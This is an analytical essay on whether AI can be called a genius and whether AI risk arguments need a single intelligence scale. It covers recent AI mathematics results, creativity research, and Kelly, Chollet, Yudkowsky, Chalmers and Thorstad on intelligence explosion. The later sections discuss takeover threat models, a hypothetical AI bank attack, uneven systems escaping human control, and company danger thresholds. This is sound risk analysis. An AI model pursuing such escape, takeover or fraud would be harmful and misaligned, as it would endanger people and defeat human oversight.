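In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, expected AI to produce "a country of yes-men on servers". Wolf had been a top student all his life and was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He could answer the questions in a book but could hardly come up with ideas that weren't already in one. He thinks it is a mistake to see Einstein as a scaled-up good student, because a breakthrough starts with a question nobody else has dared to ask. His example is Copernicus, who proposed, against everything he had learned, that the Earth might go round the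 Sun.

Some of Wolf's evidence is thin. Einstein did fail his first entrance exam for ETH Zurich, but he was 16, about two years younger than the usual candidate, and he did very well in maths and physics. Still, Wolf's disagreement with Amodei is real. Amodei treats genius as a high position on a scale that models are already climbing, while Wolf thinks that becoming a better student doesn't lead to genius.

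### The parts of genius

Scientific genius has at least six parts: knowledge, problem solving, choice of problem, originality, judgement of results, and persistence. People can have some without the others. Andrew Wiles needed great skill and seven years of work to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but Fermat had posed the problem more than 300 years earlier. Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, on evidence that did not hold up.

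The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who studies the careers of eminent scientists and artists, has proposed a formula for how creative an idea is:

creativity = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1. *p* is the initial probability that the person would come up with the idea, *u* is how useful it turns out to be, and *v* is how far she already knew that it would be useful. An obvious method that she knows will work, with *p* and *v* both at 0.9 and *u* at 1, scores 0.01. An unlikely idea that works to her surprise, with *p* and *v* both at 0.1 and *u* at 1, scores 0.81. A useless idea, with *u* at 0, scores 0 even if it was unlikely.

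The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style or theory, as when a composer writes a new fugue by the usual rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules, which allows ideas that were impossible before. Non-Euclidean geometry, which drops one of Euclid's assumptions, is an example. Wolf's idea of genius is close to the transformational kind, since he says that an Einstein-level breakthrough in Go would be something like inventing the game.

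Psychologists also disagree about whether creativity is one ability or many. John Baer had children write poems and stories and make collages, and asked expert judges to rate the results. Children's ratings in different fields correlated weakly, and hardly at all once he controlled for IQ. Researchers who use questionnaires, or tests such as listing unusual uses for a brick, tend to find more overlap between fields. Measurement error may explain part of the difference. If the ratings of a single poem and a single collage each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 would be measured as 0.2.

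Baer and James Kaufman later proposed a compromise, which they compared to an amusement park. Creative work in any field requires some intelligence, motivation and a suitable environment, just as every visitor needs a ticket, but each field also has its own requirements, as each ride does. On that view, a model's success in mathematics is some evidence that it meets the general requirements, but not much evidence that it can write a great novel.

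### Ranking Mozart against Einstein

In *Human Accomplishment* (2003), Charles Murray scored people's eminence by how much attention histories and reference books gave them. Mozart scored 100 in Western music, level with Beethoven, and Einstein scored 100 in physics, level with Newton. Murray set the top score in every field at 100, and the same method would give 100 to the most eminent darts player. The tie between Mozart and Einstein therefore doesn't show that their achievements were equal.

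Such scores compare musicians with musicians and physicists with physicists. Comparing people across fields requires either weighting the fields or arguing that neither person ranks above the other, as Chang does with Mozart and Michelangelo. The same applies to a model that proves theorems better than any living mathematician but writes mediocre novels. It may rank above a mathematician at mathematics without ranking above a novelist at anything they both do.

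Amodei's version of the claim partly avoids this problem, because a model that beat the leading specialists in every field would rank above them all, however much each field counts. But that standard is far higher than human genius. Einstein was not a Nobel-level biologist, and a model could fall well short of Amodei's description while doing things that would make any person famous.

### Solving problems that people set

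Mathematics offers the best evidence so far, because a computer can check many of the results. Lean, a programming language for proofs, has a checker that tests whether each step follows from the ones before it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he thought most difficult and significant. A model has to write a complete Lean proof or disproof, with one attempt per problem, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

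In the first runs, which Epoch AI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, mostly the work of an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372. That is roughly 234 claimed full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems posed. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

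The most famous result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers spread out. According to the hypothesis, certain zeros of a function all have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians previously had no fixed limit below 1. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," referring to the best-known prize in mathematics (quoted in The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026).

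This record lasted 45 days. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found in about six weeks with the company's model Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The proof is about 17 million lines of code long.

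The comparison with genius therefore holds in mathematics for knowledge and problem solving. Parts of Wolf's essay now look wrong, including his claim that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. But he did not change his standard to discount later results. He had already written in 2025 that models would soon produce a proof more elegant than the best human ones, and that he would not count it as a breakthrough like Einstein's, because a proof answers a question someone has already asked.

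### How original the solutions are

Boden distinguishes solutions that are new to whoever finds them from solutions that are new to the world, and AI companies have sometimes confused the two. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers.

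Nobody disputes that the Riemann results are new to the world, but it is harder to say how original the ideas are. The manuscript on the 7/8 limit describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which is combinational creativity in Boden's sense. It also draws on techniques that Alexander Dunn and other mathematicians had developed, according to Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*. Yet combining known methods can be very hard. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who says nobody imagined that anyone would prove this result without also proving the full hypothesis.

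The proof of the full hypothesis also has a precedent. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov proved an analogous statement in an easier setting, where he could use a tool from calculus that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he had the idea of replacing that tool with a series of transformations applied one after another, and that Claude determined how many were needed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet expert in the parts it worked out. Until someone writes a version that people can follow, it is too early to say whether the proof explores existing mathematics or transforms it.

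Wolf's phrase "yes-men" looks wrong in at least one respect, because models do sometimes contradict what experts believe. OpenAI reports that one of its general-purpose models disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long thought that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. In late October the company also claimed a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held belief in computer science that certain problems have no fast solution. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the scientists who proposed the hypothesis are among those examining the result.

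Even so, disproving an open conjecture is a smaller departure than the one Copernicus made, because he questioned something that hardly anyone had seen as a question. An open conjecture has two obvious answers, true and false, so a model that tries both will sometimes contradict the experts.

Under Simonton's formula, the same idea can also score low on creativity for a machine and high for a person, so one creativity score may not suit both. Astra disproved Erdős problem 74 in all six of its attempts. If it found the same counterexample each time, the idea was nearly inevitable for Astra, so *p* was close to 1 and the creativity close to zero. For a mathematician who had worked on the problem for years without finding that counterexample, *p* would be tiny and the creativity high. Six final answers are only a rough guide to *p*, however, because Simonton's *p* refers to the outset, before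 hours of search.

### Choosing questions and judging answers

OpenAI chose most of the questions. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a line of the prompt that instructs the model to resolve each problem even if it is open. The company also decided which results were significant enough to publish. A person who solved problems from someone else's list and left others to pick out the important solutions would be a formidable mathematician, but would have done only part of what Einstein did.

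Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspected the model itself had posed some of the questions on the list, because those questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has begun to do what Wolf said it couldn't, although posing a narrow question is a much smaller achievement than founding a field.

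Wolf suggested testing whether a model whose training data ends before a recent discovery generates the questions that led to it. The test would be difficult to run because nearly every model is trained on almost all available text, but it would be a far better measure of a model's ability to choose problems than another list of unsolved conjectures.

A Lean check settles whether a proof establishes its formal statement. People still have to judge whether that statement correctly expresses the famous problem and whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). About 42 per cent of OpenAI's main results came with a complete Lean proof. For the rest, readers have to rely on the manuscript or on experts with the time to study it.

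OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributes these figures to Retraction Watch, a website that tracks corrections to research. The figures are not an error rate, because nobody had checked all the papers by then. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some serious errors.

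Human mathematicians also make mistakes. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company Axiom Math reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, when it formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages. The comparison favours the human authors, because other specialists had been reading those papers for decades.

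Some of the new papers are also nearly unreadable. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a mathematician who tried to follow the solution to one of his favourite problems said he would have thrown it in the bin as a journal editor. But human experts have unpacked the proof of the 7/8 limit, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). People value great mathematicians partly for explaining why something is true, which a correct proof doesn't necessarily do.

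Judgement matters more in subjects that have no equivalent of Lean. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers about AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, but they fit a pattern in which agents carry out the work competently and have more trouble telling whether the result is a good answer.

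### Disputes over credit

A discovery is weaker evidence of a machine's ability if a person supplied the hard part. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed a useful step to a discovery that was already well advanced, and it would be a mistake to credit Claude with the group's earlier work.

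The same month, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations, alleged that the company had used their data and ideas. OpenAI denies it. Outsiders cannot tell from either side's account how much the agents did alone.

These disputes are partly about fairness, but they also affect measurement. Scientists have always built on earlier work, and nobody thinks less of a person for building on Stepanov's ideas. But colleagues can usually ask a person who thought of what. A model was trained on millions of papers, may have been given unpublished results in a conversation, and can't reliably report where an idea came from. OpenAI has since said that it seeks no academic credit for its models' discoveries, and has made the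 experts who write up its latest results responsible for crediting the people whose ideas the models used.

OpenAI published the number of problems it had tried, but Sutherland wants a list of those the model could not solve. The list would help show whether the model solves the problems that people find easiest or has strengths of its own.

### The average person and the most creative people

Creativity tests allow a more direct comparison, though they measure a much more modest kind of creativity. In a 2026 paper, Antoine Bellemare-Pepin, Karim Jerbi and colleagues compared language models with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task. Test-takers list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. "Cat" and "dog" score badly because they often appear in similar texts, while "cat" and "treaty" do better. A computer takes seven of the valid words, measures the distance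 in meaning between each of the 21 pairs, and averages the results.

The best model, GPT-4, scored above the average person. But the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than any model, and the top tenth were further ahead. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have closed the gap.

Both parts of this result are easy to overstate. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half lies at about the 79th percentile, and the average of the top tenth at about the 96th. A model could therefore beat three people in four and still fall short of the top half's average. The top tenth of this sample contained 10,000 people, and few of them are likely to have been creative geniuses like Mozart.

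Measurement invariance is also doubtful, because the test may measure different things in people and machines. A person has to search her memory, and her score reflects how freely she makes associations. A short program with a dictionary and the distance formula could search for the seven most distant words and outscore everyone without being creative in any ordinary sense. A language model doesn't work like that, but it has learned from enormous amounts of text which words tend to occur together, which is very close to what the test measures. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model could write a good symphony or invent a theory.

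### Speed and copies

Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have two advantages over any human genius, speed and numbers. Simonton's research gives some reason to think that numbers matter. He found that, on average, the share of a scientist's papers that succeed stays roughly constant over a career, so the years with the most successes also tend to have the most failures. If the same pattern holds across copies of a model, more copies should produce more discoveries.

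But the chance of success per attempt differs greatly between problems. Astra solved five of the Erdős problems, succeeding in 14 of its 20 attempts at them. Its 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. If each of those attempts had had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, all 172 would have failed only about 3 per cent of the time, so the average chance was probably below 2 per cent. Ten attempts are enough to solve a problem with a one-in-three chance per attempt 98 per cent of the time, but no number of attempts will solve a problem that needs an idea the model never produces.

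Copies of the same model are especially likely to share a blind spot because they have the same training, whereas fifty million people would differ in education, taste and stubbornness. Developers can vary the instructions and add randomness, which helps, though it is unclear how much. A better model can achieve more than repeated runs of the same one. OpenAI's October model solved many of the remaining Erdős problems, although it did not have to follow Epoch AI's rules.

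Even if every copy of an AI system has some chance of a breakthrough, someone has to find the successes. Suppose that one paper in 30,000 contains a breakthrough, and that a reviewer never misses one but mistakes 1 per cent of ordinary papers for breakthroughs. If the copies wrote 30,000 papers, she would get about 300 false alarms for each real discovery. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can filter out incorrect proofs, but not correct ones that are uninteresting. In history or psychology, with no equivalent tool, she would have to read all 300.

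The benefit of faster thinking is also limited, because it doesn't shorten experiments. If a biologist spends half of a two-year project thinking and half waiting for cells to grow, thinking 100 times faster shortens the project only to just over a year. If thinking takes 90 per cent of the time, the same increase makes the project about nine times faster. Amodei allowed for such delays when he predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a tenfold gain, even though the model might think 100 times faster than a person. Work in mathematics doesn't have to wait for experiments. Anthropic needed 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and by November it could do the same in 30 hours.

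Speed and copies can therefore replace persistence almost completely, since a machine that works for 72 hours doesn't get discouraged and another copy can continue from its notes. They can partly replace originality where there is a quick and reliable check, because many copies can test a great many unlikely ideas. They are a poor substitute for the ability to choose a problem or recognise an important answer, because more attempts make those choices harder. On the evidence up to November 2026, "genius" is a fair description of what AI systems can do with a well-posed mathematical problem, but whether they could do the rest of Einstein's work is still a guess.

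## Whether arguments about AI risk need a single scale

Many warnings about AI begin with the forecast that machines will become smarter than people. If "smarter than people" has no meaning, no event could show that forecast to be right or wrong. Kevin Kelly, who considers the phrase meaningless, makes five claims against the idea of a takeover by superhuman AI.

Kelly argues first that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person can do, and he knows of no evidence that a parrot, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla can be ranked on a single line. Second, he thinks that human minds are not general-purpose and that AI won't be either, because engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. Third, he claims that imitating human thought in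 another material will cost too much. Real computers have limited memory and time, and growing artificial brain tissue would be an expensive way to produce a human brain when people can have a child in nine months. Fourth, he argues that no dimension of intelligence is infinite, and that the limit may not be far above us. Finally, he argues that thinking alone doesn't solve problems. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

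The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thinks that people who fear superintelligence imagine intelligence as a magic potion that solves any problem if a machine has enough of it. In his view, intelligence consists of mechanisms for gaining knowledge about particular things and using it to pursue particular goals, and gaining knowledge requires testing ideas against the world.

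In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He wrote that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human, and that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He thought intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so nobody could increase it without limit by improving the brain alone, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't increase the output of a whole factory. He also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes and answers the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded.

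Most of these claims imply that superhuman AI would be slow, expensive or less powerful than people expect, and they could all be true even if intelligence could be measured on a single scale. Only the claim that no such scale exists could make the forecast meaningless, and Kelly doesn't apply it consistently. He ends his essay by calling superhuman AI highly unlikely but not impossible, like an asteroid strike, but a meaningless statement can't be unlikely. He also predicts that no single AI will do everything better than people do, which is a meaningful claim that could turn out to be false.

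### Better at everything

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that superintelligence could exist even if all five of his claims were true, because it would only have to outperform people. The post uses the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major league centre fielder is far better than the blogger at all of them, a relation called dominance, and is therefore a better centre fielder however much throwing counts compared with running.

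Kelly's point about specialists doesn't rule out a general AI system that outperforms people. Professional centre fielders run more slowly than Olympic sprinters but faster than most people. Similarly, a general AI system could lose to the best chess engine and still beat every person at chess.

Kelly's better evidence comes from the industrial revolution. Two hundred years later, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. But he accepts that machines as a class can outdo any individual physically, and the class is often what matters. A factory owner who wants to replace workers, for example, can buy several machines. MIRI similarly sees little practical difference between one AI system and a hundred that together behave as if they had a single goal.

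A commenter on the Princeton post objects that coaches know which skills make a good centre fielder, but nobody has an equally good list for intelligence. A machine could beat people at everything on a list and still do worse at something the list leaves out. The post predicts that machines will overtake people in one dimension after another, so there may never be a single day when they become smarter than us.

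This reply gives "smarter than people" a clear but very demanding meaning. A system that could shut down a country's power grid would be dangerous even if it were bad at telling jokes and navigating a kitchen.

### An order among learners

Chollet supports his claim with the no-free-lunch theorem. Yudkowsky replies that we live in a world with patterns, and that some learners find more of them than others. He compares four ways of predicting a sequence of coin tosses.

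The narrowest is a fixed rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the tosses instead. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 5/6 that the next flip is heads. A person can also notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would only settle on a probability of 1/3 for heads. The broadest learner is a Solomonoff inductor, an ideal predictor that no computer can run exactly. It can learn any sequence that a sufficiently short program generates.

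Laplace's rule doesn't dominate the fixed rule, because the fixed rule is right from the first toss if the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. Suppose a player using either rule bets on the side the rule gives the higher probability, and picks at random if the two are equal. With this coin, a player using Laplace's rule loses only about one more bet on average than a player using the fixed rule, however long the game lasts. With a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the fixed rule loses about 860 more bets than Laplace's rule in 1,000 tosses. In games of that length, the fixed rule would do better overall only if the 73 per cent coins outnumbered the 7 per cent coins by nearly 800 to one.

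Yudkowsky's ordering, which he calls informal, is reasonable. It holds under almost any plausible weights because each learner finds nearly all the patterns that a narrower one finds, and many more. People and language models don't fit such an ordering because each group does better than the other on some tests.

Yudkowsky's other reply to Chollet doesn't require ranking minds on a single scale. He notes that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't. If AI systems had a similar practical advantage over people, he argues, there would be good reason to worry, whether or not Chollet called it a difference in intelligence. He also asks why Chollet's argument doesn't prove that humans can't achieve much more than chimpanzees, who also depend on their bodies and surroundings. He thinks the achievements of people with high IQs don't show what a mind of a very different design could do.

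The octopus comparison is more useful for an argument about risk than Yudkowsky's other replies, because it concerns what a system can do to others. But his own definition of intelligence again makes it a number. In the 2008 post *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, he proposed dividing a system's optimization power by the resources it uses. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) uses "optimization power" for intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense, and argues that people can usefully discuss AGI before they have a precise definition, as they did with self-driving cars.

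Dividing performance by resources makes sense for comparing designs, but it can mislead about danger. Suppose one program finds 10 security flaws using one computer, and another finds 1,000 using 1,000 computers. The first is ten times as efficient, but the second is a greater threat to anyone whose software contains the flaws.

### An explosion without general intelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers worked out how much of I. J. Good's argument, in which machines design ever better machines, holds without general intelligence. In *The Singularity* (2010), he first states the argument in the usual way and admits that it assumes people can measure intelligence and compare it between systems. He then replaces intelligence with two specific capacities, which he calls G and H.

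G is a capacity that amplifies itself, so a system with more of it can build systems with more still. Chalmers suggests programming ability. H is a capacity that people care about for other reasons, such as the ability to do science, create weapons or take over the world. His argument has two premises:

1. People can build a system with more G than they have, and from then on, any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the G of the best system that its owner can build.
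2. A large enough increase in G always produces a given increase in H.

It follows that G will explode, and H with it, unless something stops these systems from using their abilities. A war might stop them, or people might decide not to build them. Chalmers thinks that a lack of motivation is the most likely obstacle.

Suppose human programmers have a G of 100 and can write a program with a G of 110. That program can write one with a G of at least 121, which can write one with at least 133, and so on. The score passes 1,000 after 25 generations. The programs in this example only need to be good at programming.

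The argument still needs a scale for programming ability that supports ratios. Chalmers acknowledges in his original version that some rescaled measure of intelligence, perhaps a logarithmic one, would almost certainly make the argument fail. He restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with intuition.

The choice of scale matters much less if the worry is that AI systems will reach a dangerous level of ability. Suppose a series of systems has programming scores of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and any system with a score of at least 1,000 could break into any bank. The eleventh system, which scores 1,024, is the first that could do this. On a logarithmic scale the threshold has a different value, but the eleventh system is still the first to cross it. A warning about banks therefore requires only a ranking of systems by programming ability, a threshold, and some reason to expect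 that programmers or their programs will reach it.

Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be too anthropocentric. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that such a measure will at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in what it measures would still matter. He tells critics who, like Chollet, stress bodies and culture that if intelligence requires these, engineers can put AI in a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. He argues that this might slow progress but wouldn't prevent it.

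### Whether the scale returns through correlation

Chalmers describes the link between G and H as a correlation, which sounds like a general factor. If programming ability rose together with ability in science, persuasion, strategy and everything else, it would itself be a rough measure of general intelligence.

His premise, however, is that for every level *y* of H, there is a level *x* of G such that every system above *x* in G is also above *y* in H. This differs from an ordinary correlation, because two abilities can be perfectly correlated in rank without meeting this condition. Suppose G is programming ability and a system's persuasion score is 10G/(G + 1). The better programmer is then always more persuasive, but even an explosion in programming ability would leave persuasion below 10.

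The condition can also hold when existing systems show no correlation. Persuasion might vary randomly until G reaches 1,000 and then rise steadily with G. If every system so far had a G below 1,000, a researcher would find no link between the two abilities, but the explosion would still happen. So the correlations between language models' benchmark scores are only weak evidence about the premise.

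Chalmers makes the premise easier to satisfy in two ways. It has to hold for only one type of system, since an explosion could occur among systems of that type. And G may be linked to the capacity to create systems with H, even if it isn't linked to H directly. For example, a program with no social skills might write another that could persuade almost anyone. He considers it an open question how closely different capacities go together, but suspects that enough of them do for an explosion to be interesting.

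On balance, Chalmers avoids the need for a single scale in an argument about one danger. Someone who worries about hacking need only explain why better programmers would build better hackers. But many people who expect an intelligence explosion also expect it to bring superhuman science, diplomacy and military strategy. They need either a separate reason for each of these abilities or a general reason for all of them to improve together, and the general reason would come close to assuming a single scale.

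### Whether the growth would continue

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists, but questions whether it would grow explosively. He thinks the claim that it would is extraordinary and that nobody has provided strong enough evidence for it.

Thorstad argues, in part, that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. He also expects bottlenecks, such as parts of an algorithm that nobody can speed up. Energy, money and the laws of physics impose further limits.

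These objections apply to programming ability as much as to intelligence, so Chalmers can't avoid them by replacing intelligence with programming ability. Suppose the first program is 10 per cent better than its human creators, the next is 5 per cent better than the first, and each later gain is half the one before. The improvements never stop, but together they come to only about 21 per cent.

Chalmers argues against such diminishing returns. He says that the fairly small difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this confuses design capacity with intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design such a machine. Putting the argument entirely in terms of design capacity doesn't help either, because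 it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything. Thorstad is right about this example, and even a better one from the early days of computing couldn't show that growth would continue through dozens of generations.

His own evidence about growth is less secure, because some of it depends on the choice of scale. He observes that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear improvements in results such as the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. Kelly reports that Ray Kurzweil similarly told him that each new level of ability takes exponentially more complexity. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to score a hundred times as much. If a program gains 100 rating points a year, its rating therefore rises linearly, while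 the ratio of its expected score to that of a fixed opponent rises exponentially. Other measures, such as the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, have also risen exponentially in recent years.

Thorstad's stronger point is that people who claim enormous increases in intelligence should explain what has increased. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would conclude that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

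Thorstad discusses newer arguments that AI could be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. One is in a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, which considers more ordinary abilities such as hacking, acquiring money, coordinating, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad thinks defenders of these arguments have more to prove. If progress is slower, people have more time to respond and other AI projects have more time to catch up, so a single system is less likely to gain control of the world. It is also hard to explain how such abilities could destroy humanity, when even deliberately using every nuclear weapon probably wouldn't. And if the danger is distant, safety research on today's systems may be useless by then.

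A better scale of intelligence would not remove these serious difficulties. Carlsmith's argument depends on what a system could do with a particular set of abilities and whether anyone could stop it.

### How one score can misorder danger

Suppose an attack on a bank works only if all five of its steps succeed. System A has a 0.8 chance of succeeding at each step. System B has a 0.99 chance at four of them but only 0.1 at the other, which might be persuading an employee to hand over a password. If the steps are independent, the chance that the attack works is the product of the five chances.

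| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the five steps | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Plan succeeds when the system acts alone | 33% | 10% |
| Plan succeeds when a person with a 0.8 chance does B's weak step | 33% | 77% |
| Plan succeeds when the system can try each step ten times | Almost 100% | 65% |

B has the higher average, but acting alone it is less than a third as likely to complete the plan. The economist Michael Kremer used the same multiplication in his O-ring model of economic development, which Thorstad mentions as an analogy for bottlenecks in AI progress. Kremer named the model after the rubber seal whose failure was enough to destroy the space shuttle *Challenger*, however well the other parts worked.

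The geometric mean ranks the two systems correctly when they act alone, with 0.8 for A and 0.63 for B, because it is the fifth root of the plan's chance of success. But it ranks them incorrectly once a person helps. If a fraudster who is good at talking to bank employees does B's weak step, the plan becomes more than twice as likely to succeed with B as with A. A gains nothing from the same help because it is already as good as the fraudster at that step.

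If the bank doesn't notice failed attempts and either system can try each step ten times, A is ahead again. No score calculated from the systems' abilities alone can give the right order in all these cases. Which system is more dangerous also depends on who might work with it and how many chances it would get.

Morris and colleagues suggest that very uneven systems may be less likely to escape human control, because they depend on people to fill the gaps in their abilities. System B, for example, needs someone to talk to the bank's employees, and that person has a chance to notice the plan and stop it, unless they also want to rob the bank. Morris and colleagues also warn that a system with superhuman skill in one area and no common sense could cause accidents by pursuing a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences.

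An index of jaggedness would show that B is more uneven than A, but not which step B is weak at. That weakness offers little safety if it's easy to hire someone to do the step, but much more if only a few dozen specialists in the world could do it and most of them would refuse.

### Thresholds for separate dangers

AI companies mostly judge severe risks one domain at a time. Under their safety frameworks, as Morris and colleagues describe them, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI look for sharp rises in specific dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In September 2026 OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach its Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI could make that classification without deciding whether Astra was smarter than a person, or how its skill at hacking compared with its skill at chemistry.

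A threshold requires only an ordering of ability, because the company just has to decide whether a model is above or below the line. It also doesn't require weighting one domain against another. A model that is excellent at hacking crosses the cybersecurity threshold no matter how badly it does in biology, whereas averaging the two scores could hide its hacking ability.

Separate thresholds can still miss a system that is fairly good at everything. If a company sets a threshold of 0.9 for each of the five steps in the bank attack, B crosses four thresholds and A crosses none, although A is more than three times as likely to complete the plan alone. The company could avoid this by testing whole plans as well as separate steps. Morris and colleagues note that catastrophic actions rarely depend on one narrow skill. Planning an attack with a biological weapon, for instance, would require combining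 reasoning with knowledge of the field.

For this reason, they want developers to track a model's general level of ability as well as its peaks. They expect a rise in the general level to make new dangerous peaks more likely. The general level may also give some warning of dangers nobody has put on the list, since a company can't set a threshold for an ability it hasn't thought of.

A general score gives more warning of a dangerous ability when abilities rise together more closely. Among language models, scores on benchmarks from different categories typically correlate at about 0.68. Suppose that a general score and some unlisted ability correlate at this level and are jointly normal, and that the ability becomes dangerous two standard deviations above the average model. About 2 per cent of all models would then be past that point, compared with about 19 per cent of models exactly two standard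 deviations above average on the general score.

A high general score is therefore a good reason to test a model for a wider range of dangers, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. By the same calculation, only about 19 per cent of models exactly at the danger line would have general scores two or more standard deviations above average. A company that ran extra tests only on models that scored this high would miss the other 81 per cent. It would be even more likely to miss a specialist, such as a model trained only to design proteins, which might fail most of the questions used to calculate a general score but still help someone make a toxin.

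## How the choice of scale changes a forecast

Forecasters usually predict when AI will reach some level of ability by extending a line through past results, so the date depends on what the vertical axis measures. The two best-known graphs of AI progress have different shapes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score based on many benchmarks, has risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024, by about 14 points a year. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. The time horizon, a measure from the non-profit METR, has grown exponentially, doubling every few months.

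### Two pictures of the same progress

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. The method that METR (2026) describes amounts to

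chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

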